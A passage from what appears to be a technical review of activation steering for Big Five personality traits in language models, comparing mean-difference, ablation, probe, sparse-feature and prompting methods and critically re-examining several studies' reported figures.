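In Llama 3 8B, the average gap between high and low steering was 2.64 points on a five-point scale with the hybrid method, 1.47 with the fixed layer alone, and 0.98 with the prompt's own layer alone. In Gemma 3 4B, the gap was 2.8 with the hybrid method and 2.06 with the fixed layer. These gains are large and a little surprising, because Llama's gap would be about 1.4 if the two effects combined in proportion to their weights. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a small push at a sensitive layer affects the first words of a reply and that the rest of the reply amplifies it. That is possible, but they also report that steering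 became much weaker once the second weight exceeded about 0.3, so the benefit depends on keeping that weight within a fairly narrow range.

The measures in this procedure show how much steering at a layer changes the output, but not whether the output moves towards the trait. A layer would score well even if steering there only changed how the model starts its sentences. Steering with the whole set of candidate layers and judging the text would test this more directly, but would be much slower.

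### Collapse into repetition

A larger coefficient makes the trait stronger until the text becomes incoherent. Part of the reason is that each transformer layer rescales the activation, a list of numbers, before using it. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the scaled steering vector, at right angles to it, has length 30. Their sum has length 31.6, and after rescaling, the original activation accounts for only a tenth of the squared length. Later layers then receive mostly the steering vector, which is the same for every token and contains no information about the question. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model also becomes more likely to repeat it.

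In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks whether to text a man called Edguin to clear things up and apologise, and the model is supposed to choose between four pieces of advice. With a CAA vector for neuroticism added at a coefficient of 2, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck and didn't know what to do, and it never chose. The repeated sentence is very neurotic, so a judge that scored only the trait might count this reply as a success.

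Researchers therefore set a minimum standard for text quality and look for the strongest steering that meets it. Jin and colleagues require an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100 from a judge model. Blas and colleagues measure fluency with a small classifier trained on sentences that linguists marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They stop raising the coefficient when average fluency falls below 95% of its unsteered level, when more than 5% of replies fall below 90% of that level, or when the answers repeat word for word for three steps in a row. Frising and Balcells stopped at ±0.4 after observing gibberish beyond it.

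Bhandari and colleagues aim for a fluency of at least 3.5 out of 5, though several of their published averages are slightly lower. The fluency judge's instructions, as printed in their appendix, are for rating the personality trait instead. This is probably a copying mistake, because the two scores differ. For example, Llama steered towards low neuroticism gets 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency. Still, it is unclear what the judge was told to assess.

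In one of their examples, the output nearly breaks down. The model is steered towards low conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay for a test. It answers that it would improvise, then that it would play video games. After a stammer ("I don I don wanna do this anymore!"), it adds that its brain hurts and it wants to sleep. The answer is recognisably unconscientious, but it doesn't resemble how most lazy students write.

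Steering can also reduce accuracy on tasks unrelated to personality. At a coefficient of 4, the lowest Bhandari and colleagues used, Llama's accuracy on MMLU changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 percentage points, depending on the trait and the sign. On ARC-Challenge, a test of hard science questions, the changes ranged from −6 to +2 points. Bhandari and colleagues say that they asked 500 ARC questions, but all eleven Llama accuracies are even whole percentages. That would be very unlikely with 500 questions but would always happen with 50, in which case a six-point drop is three more wrong answers. Ministral 8B, steered at a coefficient of 6, lost up to 5.4 points on MMLU and up to 9 on ARC. Bhandari and colleagues describe general ability as well preserved, which seems fair for Llama but rather generous for Ministral.

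### Removing a direction and steering with a classifier

Directional ablation removes a direction from the activations instead of adding it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here u is the trait direction scaled to length 1, and h · u measures how far the activation h lies along it. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the mean difference is (2, 1, 0), and the first pair of texts has activations (3, 2, 1) for the high text and (1, 1, 1) for the low one. Ablation turns both into (−0.2, 0.4, 1). This erases the difference between the two texts, so ablation offers no way to choose a pole. In this example it would still push activations towards the low pole rather than make them neutral, because zero along this direction lies beyond the low text.

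Probe steering usually means adding the weights of a classifier trained to tell texts high in a trait from texts low in it. *Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta, ICML workshop, 2026) compared addition, ablation and probe steering on the Big Five in small Llama models. Only adding a mean difference reliably raised and lowered all five traits. Probe steering and ablation gave partial control at best. In *The Steerable Self*, which seems to be an earlier version of the same study, addition at the best layer raised the judge's average scores by about 25%.

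The ablation result follows largely from the formula, since an operation without a sign can hardly work in both directions. The failure of probe steering is more informative, because a classifier's weights have a sign and could have worked. It fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best detectors of truthfulness were worse at steering than the mean difference. Jin and colleagues also found that the mean difference steered better when both methods had to keep the same level of coherence. Averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, CAA reached trait scores of 42, 64 and 68 out of 100 in three models, compared with 32, 59 and 50 for a classifier direction.

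Blas and colleagues report a much larger advantage for the mean difference, but it may partly reflect which activations they used. They compared six kinds of vector in 14 models. On open-ended questions, one version of the mean difference had the strongest effect in 89.5% of cases, while none of the four classifier versions exceeded 2.1%. Unlike the rest, that version was computed from the model's activations while it stated, for example, "I like to see the best in others". The classifiers learned from activations on the model's "Yes" or "No" when asked whether such a statement described it. They separated the two sides perfectly every time, probably because "Yes" and "No" are so easy to tell apart.

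The sixth vector was a mean difference computed from the same "Yes" and "No" activations. It won 1.2% of the open-ended cases, no better than the classifiers. This suggests that most of the advantage came from using whole statements and very little from the choice between a mean difference and a classifier.

Steering with several classifiers in turn creates a further problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that the first intervention changes the activations, so the next classifier receives values unlike any in its training data, and the text can become incoherent. The paper proposes training each classifier on activations that the earlier interventions have already shifted.

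The studies disagree about which traits are easiest to steer. Sheta found that agreeableness and extraversion were the most reliable to steer and that neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, which combined automatic scores with human judgement, found conscientiousness and neuroticism the most reliable. Bhandari and colleagues found a gap of 3.0 points between high and low neuroticism steering in Llama 3 8B, but only 1.0 in Ministral 8B. Since the result differs between two models in the same paper, a finding that neuroticism is hard to steer is better understood as applying to a particular model, dataset and judge than to language models in general.

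### One benchmark, four conditions

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on the Big Five, using TRAIT, a benchmark of everyday situations. In each item, a user asks for advice and the model chooses between options that reflect the high or low pole of a trait. TRAIT normally compares the options' probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before choosing, which also shows whether it can still answer properly.

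They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in four conditions: without steering, with CAA at ±2, with a prompt describing the desired personality, and with one sparse feature per trait. The trait score is the share of valid answers that were high-pole options. In each pair below, the first number is for steering or prompting towards the high pole and the second is for the low pole.

| Trait | No steering | CAA | Prompt | Sparse feature |
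|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.10 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

The next table gives the percentage of answers that were valid, meaning that the model wrote coherently and made a choice.

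| Trait | No steering | CAA | Prompt | Sparse feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 96.0 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 96.8 | 94.2 / 99.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 95.8 | 93.0 / 80.0 | 98.5 / 97.6 | 96.1 / 98.5 |
| Extraversion | 97.7 | 92.4 / 86.2 | 98.7 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 97.2 |
| Neuroticism | 95.9 | 14.1 / 28.3 | 96.9 / 98.3 | 96.1 / 94.4 |
| Openness | 95.9 | 93.8 / 97.1 | 96.9 / 99.0 | 95.1 / 94.7 |

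The sparse features moved every trait in the intended direction at both signs, and the model still gave a valid answer almost every time. No other condition combined these two results, although the prompt failed only on high conscientiousness, by 0.01. But for openness, the feature's scores at the two signs differ by only 0.03.

CAA's best-looking score, 0.93 for high neuroticism, is its least trustworthy, because it comes from the one answer in seven that survived the collapse, and those questions may be unusual. On conscientiousness and extraversion, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the score, which suggests that the size of the push mattered more than its sign. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5 if the options are evenly split, so a shift towards random answers could explain the fall on conscientiousness from 0.87 to 0.72 and 0.76, but not the fall on extraversion,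 which moved away from 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method has "superior stability and performance" compared with CAA. The evidence for stability is good, at least at these settings, but the evidence for performance is mixed. CAA separated the two poles of agreeableness by 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the sparse feature, and the two poles of openness by 0.26, compared with 0.03, with no meaningful loss of valid answers.

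The comparison was also uneven. Zhang and colleagues ran CAA at a single coefficient, taken from earlier experiments that used a different model, Llama 2, and vectors from a different kind of data. They also ran it at whichever layer, between 6 and 13, suited the sparse feature, which they had selected by searching all layers and several coefficients. A collapse on neuroticism at both signs is typical of too large a coefficient. Trying CAA at 0.5 and 1, and at a few other layers, would have shown whether the method or its settings caused the collapse.

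The prompt did better than Zhang and colleagues' discussion suggests. They concentrate on conscientiousness and neuroticism, where the prompt had little effect, but it separated the poles of extraversion and openness more widely than the sparse features did. Averaged over the five traits, the gap between high and low is 0.17 for both methods, so on this model and benchmark, finding five features among about a million gave no more control on average than writing a few sentences.

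### Sparse features against simpler methods

In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, prompting was the best way to steer Gemma 2 models on general concepts, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Arad and colleagues showed that part of this weakness came from how researchers selected features, by choosing them for their effect on the output instead. Zhang and colleagues also select features by output, which may be why theirs steer better than the earlier AxBench results would suggest.

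Tang and colleagues compare methods on a task closer to personality, in which a model plays 26 characters. That is enough characters to identify a method that fails badly, but too few to rank two methods that both work. Scores of 73.1% and 76.9% differ by only one character (19 versus 20 out of 26), and the margin of error around a score of 75% is about 17 points in either direction.

Methods with the same name can differ greatly. "CAA" covers vectors from answer letters, whole replies and short statements, at different layers and strengths. In Blas and colleagues' results, the gaps between versions of the mean difference are larger than most of the reported gaps between sparse features and CAA.

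### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Blas and colleagues tested an earlier finding by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who had used largely the same steering method and found that prompting worked better than steering. Blas and Ferrara also co-wrote that earlier paper. The prompting method in both papers was Personality Prompting (P²), which Zhang and colleagues also tested. This time, Blas and colleagues searched every layer for the best coefficient and had GPT-5.1 score the answers to open-ended questions about hypothetical situations.

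Steering beat P² in 11 of the 14 models. It lost in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, and in the 1B version it produced only one valid result. The overall score adds up how high a method can push each trait and how low, with a maximum of 10:

| Model | Steering | P² |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Blas and colleagues describe the gains as 3.6% to 16.4%, which understates them. Each trait is scored as the high score plus six minus the low score, so a method with no effect gets 6. Above that baseline, steering gained 2.5 points in Olmo, nearly twice the 1.3 points gained by P². By the same measure, prompting had twice the effect of steering in Gemma 3 27B.

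This comparison was also slightly uneven, this time in favour of steering, because its layer and coefficient were tuned for every trait and direction while P² followed a fixed procedure. A similar search over prompts might have reversed some of the closer results. The answers were at most 64 tokens long and all began with "I would", so they don't show whether either method's effect lasts through a long conversation.

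Which method works better may matter less, because the two work well together. Combining P² with the steering vector beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. Panickssery and colleagues had also found that a vector added to the effect of a prompt.

Steering can also change in the middle of a reply. Blas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write an essay on *Finding Nemo* while they switched between vectors for conformity to feminine norms, sadism and conformity to masculine norms. The essay opens with love and care, then portrays Nemo's father as a manipulator who enjoys his son's suffering, and finally describes the father's steely resolve. An ordinary prompt, fixed before the reply starts, can't easily do this. The researchers had to adjust the coefficients somewhat by hand to keep the text fluent.

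In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning matched the target personality most closely but made the models worse at other tasks. Prompting matched it almost as closely, with very little loss of ability. Steering was competitive, and they recommend it mainly as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning that can be switched on while the model runs. Openness was unusually difficult, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' sparse feature.

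How well steering compares with other methods also depends on what one tries to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covered 50 behaviours and found that specific stylistic cues and simple kinds of misbehaviour, such as power-seeking and hallucination, were highly steerable, while whole identities were much less so. A Big Five trait probably lies in between, because it is broader than a habit of using exclamation marks but narrower than a whole identity, which also includes a biography and opinions.

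### When the prompt and the vector disagree

In most of these experiments, the prompt is either neutral or supportive of the steering. Frising and Balcells also tested what happens when it is neither. They gave Llama 3.3 70B five statements expressing high extraversion, such as "I make friends easily", and five expressing low extraversion, such as "I have little to say". They then told it to pick the five of the ten that suited it best.

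Steering worked when the prompt specified no personality. As the coefficient rose from −0.4 to 0.4, the model went from picking introverted statements to picking extraverted ones. The shift was uneven, as expected when the model can only choose whole statements. The vector from activations averaged over the prompt was the most reliable. The vector from the reply gave a more gradual shift but was less reliable, and the one from the last token of the prompt did not work reliably.

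Then they added a description of an extraverted character to the system prompt. The model picked the extraverted statements at every coefficient, even the most negative, so the description cancelled the steering.

On open-ended questions, such as describing a difficult decision or dealing with an unhappy customer, the text hardly changed whatever the coefficient. Frising and Balcells read the replies rather than scoring them, so they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that the setting may have the same effect as the character description. Someone answering a customer complaint is already expected to be patient and polite, which would make it hard for a vector to make the model less so.

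They conclude that natural-language instructions dominate steering. Their results show this for their own method, but that method steers weakly. It uses regression weights, which tend to be better at detecting a concept than at changing it, and adds them only at the last token before the reply. Blas and colleagues added mean differences from whole statements at every token and got large changes in open-ended answers. However, their prompts either supported the vector or were neutral, so they did not test it against a description of the opposite personality. A fair test would give the model a description of an extravert and add a strong introversion vector at every token of its reply.

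## Whether a trait has two opposite ends inside the model

Researchers usually assume that a single direction covers both extraversion and introversion. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), for example, computes one direction for each Big Five trait from 200 contrastive pairs, and reverses the sign of the conscientiousness direction for a persona low in conscientiousness.

Personality questionnaires put the two opposite ends of a trait on one scale, but a model may represent them separately. If it does, weakening one end is not the same as strengthening the other.

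### One axis or two directions

A model could store extraversion and introversion as two ends of one axis, like the wheel, or as two separate directions, like the pedals. It could also have a single axis but already be near one end of it, like a wheel turned almost as far as it will go. For a vector that runs from neutral text to the high pole, these arrangements predict different results:

| How the model stores the trait | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
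|---|---|---|
| One axis, with the model near the middle | The trait rises | The opposite pole appears, about as strongly |
| Two separate directions | The trait rises | Any existing trait fades, but the opposite pole does not appear |
| One axis, with the model already near the high end | Little changes | The trait falls a long way |

Most personality work uses the mean difference between the two poles, which makes it hard to tell whether the model represents a trait as one axis or as two separate directions. Suppose a model has one value for extraversion and another for introversion, and negative values have no effect on later layers. Neutral text gives (0, 0), extraverted text (2, 0) and introverted text (0, 2), so the mean difference is (2, −2). Adding this vector to the neutral values turns extraversion on, and subtracting it turns introversion on, even though the model has no single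 axis for the two.

Contrasting each pole with neutral text avoids this problem but creates another, because both contrasts then include whatever separates expressive text from neutral text. *Personality Vector* (2025) had a similar problem with vectors made from weights instead of activations. Each vector was the difference between a model's weights before and after training on one pole. Subtracting a high-pole vector from the original model lowered the model's questionnaire score for the trait, and subtracting a low-pole vector raised it. This is consistent with a single axis, but removing a tendency the model already had could have the same effect. The altered models also began giving disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The vectors for different traits overlapped considerably, so subtracting any of them also removed some of the model's general ability to hold a conversation.

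Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, studied the geometry of sentiment by finding the ten directions that account for most of the activations on 100 pairs of sentences. In the Gemma models, ten directions from positive and negative sentences together captured at least 95% of the mean difference, whereas ten from either set alone captured only about 10%. This is a good reason to collect texts from both poles, but it doesn't show that the poles share an axis. The contrast between positive and negative hardly varies within a set of only positive sentences, so the main directions of that set would miss it whether or not the poles share an axis.

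### Why a one-sided feature can steer both ways

The sparse features that Zhang and colleagues found were active mostly at one pole of a trait, but subtracting some of them moved the model towards the other pole. The first finding suggests that the two poles have separate directions, but the second makes this less certain.

*AbsTopK* (2025) traces the one-sided activity to the design of the autoencoder. A feature whose value can't be negative can represent only half of an axis, so the autoencoder must either learn a second feature for the opposite direction or lose that half. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same split and notes that it requires two features for every two-ended concept. Both papers propose autoencoders whose features can take negative values.

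Suppose extraverted text has a value of 4 along a direction d, and introverted text has a value of −4. An ordinary autoencoder can learn an extraversion feature with direction d, which is 4 on extraverted text and 0 on introverted text, and an introversion feature with direction −d, which is 0 on extraverted text and 4 on introverted text. But steering bypasses the encoder, so a researcher can subtract 4d, which changes the activations exactly as adding the introversion feature at a value of 4 would.

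So a feature that fires at one pole doesn't rule out a two-ended axis. A researcher could test for one by looking for a matching feature at the other pole and checking whether the two directions are nearly opposite. Some of these matching features may already be among Zhang and colleagues' candidates, which could include features for the low pole.

Their scores on the TRAIT benchmark give some indirect evidence. The table shows how far each trait moved from its unsteered score, with the sparse feature and with a prompt:

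| Trait | Feature, towards high | Feature, towards low | Prompt, towards high | Prompt, towards low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Extraversion | +0.21 | −0.05 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| Neuroticism | +0.23 | −0.11 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Openness | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.12 |

The agreeableness score moved equally far in both directions, as a single axis predicts. But the extraversion feature raised its score four times as far as it lowered it. The score had plenty of room to fall, since the prompt lowered it by 0.23. The push towards the low pole was also at least as large as the feature's strongest recorded activation, so it should have done more than cancel any extraversion already present. The feature seems to control how much extraversion the model shows, rather than move it between extraversion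 and introversion. CAA doesn't support a clean axis either, since it lowered extraversion in the same test whether its direction was added or subtracted.

The other evidence on this feature gives more support to an axis with two opposite ends. On the detail-management tasks of the SocialEval benchmark, the model scored 0.41 with the extraversion feature added, 0.50 without steering, and 0.57 with the feature subtracted. Subtracting the feature therefore had the opposite effect to adding it, at least on these tasks, which Zhang and colleagues chose to show as characteristic.

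We can't estimate from this work how common two-way features are, because Zhang and colleagues' selection procedure would tend to discard features that worked in only one direction. A count of such features among the rejects would help.

### A separate vector for each pole

*PERSONA* avoids part of the problem by computing ten vectors, one for each pole of each Big Five trait. It tested them in Qwen2.5-7B at coefficients from −1 to +2, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the replies expressed the pole in question, from 0 to 100:

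| Pole | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent (low openness) | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary (low extraversion) | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
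| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Subtracting each vector weakened the pole it represents. The vectors for opposite poles also had strongly negative cosine similarities, which the paper takes as confirmation that they are opposites. However, the data nearly guarantee these negative similarities. For the "consistent" vector, one prompt asks for traditional methods and its counterpart asks for innovative ones, which describes the inventive pole. The "consistent" and "inventive" vectors therefore come from nearly the same subtraction in reverse order. Strongly negative similarities also occur between poles of different traits, such as calm and careless (−0.71).

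Subtracting the dependable vector left the model with a dependability score of 68.9, still fairly high. Adding the careless vector at the same coefficient raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. A reply that scores 84 for carelessness is unlikely to score 69 for dependability, so subtracting the dependable vector was a poor substitute for adding the careless one. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in the vectors' lengths.

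The conversation system in *PERSONA* uses a separate vector for each end of a trait. To make a character more reserved, for example, it adds the solitary vector instead of subtracting the outgoing one. This seems safer for anyone who needs both ends, and it requires only one more vector per trait.

### A map of 53 traits

The table shows several poles that the model expresses almost fully by default. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues studied this pattern on a much larger scale, with 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover four domains: a clinician's manner, general style and disposition (including the Big Five), teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent.

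For each trait, they computed the mean difference between replies with and without it. They added this vector at several layers with coefficients of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and had gpt-oss-20b score the new replies from 0 to 100. They classify each trait by its baseline B, which is the average score without steering, and its gain Δ, which is the increase in score from a coefficient of 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers.

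| Label | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | B ≥ 70 | Δ ≤ 10 |
| Steerable | B < 70 | Δ ≥ 10, rising with the coefficient in at least one layer |
| Intractable | B < 70 | Δ ≤ 10, or no usable contrast to compute a vector from |

Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, fits none of these definitions, but Zeng and colleagues count it as steerable. When they moved the baseline threshold to 65 or 75, no labels changed, but moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model, nearly a fifth of the map.

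| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |
| All | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | | 18 / 29 / 5 | |

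The counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 52 because safety training led it to refuse to produce examples of one harmful trait. All nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The biggest gains in Qwen3-8B were for exaggeration (42.3), impoliteness (40.8) and rigid adherence to protocol (39.3).

A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable. In both models, the natural traits were six of these seven, including empathy and trustworthiness. The psychologist approved of the seventh, an exploratory manner, only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. This supports Zeng and colleagues' view that the models' defaults follow what their training rewarded, although the evidence depends on one expert's judgement.

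Zeng and colleagues' appendix describes both ends of each Big Five trait and gives a sample question:

| Trait | High end | Low end | Sample question, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative | conventional, prefers familiar methods | Why look at an event from several perspectives? |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, reliable | disorganised, impulsive | How can someone keep track of a long project? |
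| Extraversion | lively, talkative | reserved, reflective | How should someone talk to strangers at a local event? |
| Agreeableness | warm, cooperative | critical, suspicious | How should someone answer a text that seems cold? |
| Neuroticism | watchful, prone to worry | calm, even-tempered | How much should someone worry about a slightly awkward encounter? |

Zeng and colleagues plot the individual Big Five scores instead of listing them, but the text gives some clues for Qwen3-8B. Neuroticism was among the traits with large gains. The three natural traits in the general domain were talkativeness and, probably, agreeableness and conscientiousness, since the paper uses those two as an example when it discusses natural traits in its tests of steering two traits together. If that inference is right, openness and extraversion were steerable.

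Which traits look natural depends partly on the questions. Almost any competent assistant will give an orderly answer when asked how to keep track of a long project. One of the questions was "Tell me a joke", which may partly explain why humour had a baseline of at least 70 in gpt-oss-20b.

### Traits with no room to rise

A trait that the model already shows at nearly full strength can't rise much further. This ceiling effect is the simplest explanation for the results on most of the natural traits, and it is consistent with each trait being an axis with the model near one end. In *PERSONA*, adding the dependable vector raised the score only from 93.5 to 93.7, while subtracting it lowered the score by 24.6 points. Adding the calm vector raised the score by 0.5 points, and subtracting it lowered the score by 41.3.

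The ceiling may come from the judge's scale as well as from the model. Once ordinary replies score 96 out of 100 for calmness, a much calmer reply can gain at most four points. Asking a judge which of two replies is calmer would avoid this limit, because a comparison has no maximum score. A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a model can also have its own limit. Adding their agreeableness feature left the SocialEval score for anger management at 0.52, far below the maximum, while subtracting it reduced the score to 0.29. However, this task seems to have had only about 34 questions, so the drop is around seven answers.

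A ceiling should leave scores roughly unchanged, so it doesn't explain why some natural traits fell when Zeng and colleagues tried to increase them. In gpt-oss-20b, humour dropped by 27.4 points and emotional containment, which means staying steady when a patient is distressed, dropped by 15.4. Perhaps steering made the replies worse in general, or the vectors did not represent the traits well. Either way, the "natural" label covers both traits the model already has in full and traits for which steering failed.

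Negative coefficients could distinguish a trait at its ceiling from a poor vector, but Zeng and colleagues tested only zero and positive ones, and they list the lack of a systematic negative sweep as a limitation. If subtracting the respectfulness vector made a model rude, that would suggest the vector works and the trait was already at its ceiling, whereas no change would suggest a poor vector. The map also can't show whether any of its 53 traits has an opposite end that the same vector can reach, as reversing the sign assumes.

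A few pairs of traits on the map are nearly opposites. In Qwen3-8B, respect for the pupil fell by 1.6 points under its own vector, while impoliteness rose by 40.8 under a different vector. This fits a single axis with the model already at the polite end, but it also fits two separate directions, one of them already fully active. The two traits also had different question sets, one with questions from imaginary schoolchildren and the other with questions about situations such as a roommate eating labelled food.

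### The case of neuroticism

Sheta finds that neuroticism is hard to steer in either direction, which seems to conflict with the same study's finding that addition works reliably on all five traits. Both could be true if addition moved neuroticism, but less than the other traits, or if neuroticism was hard to steer mainly with probe steering and ablation. The related abstract of *The Steerable Self* also reports that addition has the most consistent effects in both directions, and it mentions no exception for neuroticism.

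A model trained to be calm and helpful should already be near the low end of neuroticism, which would explain half of Sheta's result. Unsteered replies in *PERSONA* scored 96.1 for calmness and 13.0 for nervousness, so there was little neuroticism to remove. But if the starting point were the only factor, adding neuroticism should be easy, because there is a lot of room to increase it.

Training might also make the model resist sounding anxious. Studies of prompting provide some support for this. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) found that neuroticism was the weak trait under every prompting method tested, and suggests that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), models prompted to be neurotic did not show the trait in their questionnaire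 answers, and human readers did not detect it either. But more detailed prompts seem to help. *PERSONA* compared methods on Llama 3 8B, using a scale on which the scores for the two poles add up to a maximum of 10. A prompt with a single adjective scored 7.2 for neuroticism, and a more detailed prompt scored 9.5.

Steering often works when prompting doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' prompt hardly raised neuroticism, whereas their sparse feature raised it more than any other trait. Neuroticism also had one of the larger gains in Qwen3-8B on the 53-trait map, and Bhandari and colleagues found a wide gap between high and low neuroticism in Llama 3 8B. These models have an internal direction that produces anxious text. Training may make them less likely to produce such text when prompted, but a steering vector can still activate the direction.

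Social undesirability is a poor guide to which traits will be hard to steer, so the training explanation does not extend to the undesirable pole of every trait. The self-interested vector raised its score only from 7.7 to 20.8 even at the highest coefficient, but carelessness, which is also undesirable, rose from 2.8 to 96.2 in the same model. In Llama 3 8B, *PERSONA* reached 4.75 out of 5 for the antagonistic pole of agreeableness. The most steerable traits on Zeng and colleagues' map include impoliteness and hallucination, which developers try hard to train out.

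The remaining explanation is that the vectors were poor, or were good but applied at the wrong layer or strength, and the evidence for this is better. At a coefficient of 1, the nervous vector in *PERSONA* raised the score to 45.5 at layer 20 but only to 19.5 at layer 15 and 21.2 at layer 25. Doubling the coefficient at layer 20 raised it to 96.8. Someone who had tried only layer 15, or stopped at a low coefficient, would have concluded that neuroticism is hard to steer. Averaging over layers can mislead in the same way. At a coefficient of 1, the average gain across the five layers tested was 10.5 points, just enough to count as steerable under Zeng and colleagues' threshold, although the gain at the best layer was 32.5.

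The breadth of the trait may also matter. *PERSONA* defines its neurotic pole mainly by anxiety and sensitivity to stress, whereas neuroticism in the NEO-PI-R also includes angry hostility, depression and impulsiveness. An anxious reply hedges and asks for reassurance, while an angry one is blunt. If a dataset mixes anxious and angry replies, some of the differences between these replies and calm text will cancel in the average, and the resulting vector may have only a weak effect in both directions.

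Poor vectors or settings are therefore the most likely reason that neuroticism was hard to increase in Sheta's models, and it was hard to reduce because the models were already calm. Sheta could test this by computing separate vectors for anxiety and anger and trying each at several layers and strengths. Repeating the test on the same models before chat training would show whether that training also makes neuroticism harder to steer.

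## Whether one trait can be changed without changing the others

A vector that makes a model more extraverted may also make it kinder, calmer or more careless. If steering one trait regularly changes the others, the five trait vectors can't be used as independent controls, and someone who wants a more imaginative chatbot may change the rest of its personality too. Most studies measure only the trait they steer, so they can't detect these side effects.

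### Overlap and how to remove it

Cosine similarity measures how much two directions overlap:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a · b is their dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates, extraversion has the direction e = (1, 0), and openness has the direction o = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, 0.6. Adding o to an activation therefore also moves it 0.6 units towards extraversion.

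To remove the overlap, one subtracts the part of o that lies along e, which is the projection of o onto e:

o′ = o − (o · e)e = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Rescaled to length 1, this becomes (0, 1), which is orthogonal to e, so adding it no longer moves the activation along e. But its cosine similarity with the original openness direction is only 0.8, because it lacks the part that openness shared with extraversion. Removing that part helps if it was a confound, such as cheerful wording. If it belonged to both traits, the new direction leaves out some of what openness is.

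The result depends on which vector one keeps. Keeping o and correcting e gives (0.8, −0.6) for extraversion. Symmetric orthogonalisation avoids the choice by turning both vectors away from each other by the same angle, which gives (0.95, −0.32) for e and (0.32, 0.95) for o. The new vectors are orthogonal and close to the originals. However, the new openness vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the original extraversion direction, so this method only halves the unwanted push along it.

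### Six versions of the Big Five vectors

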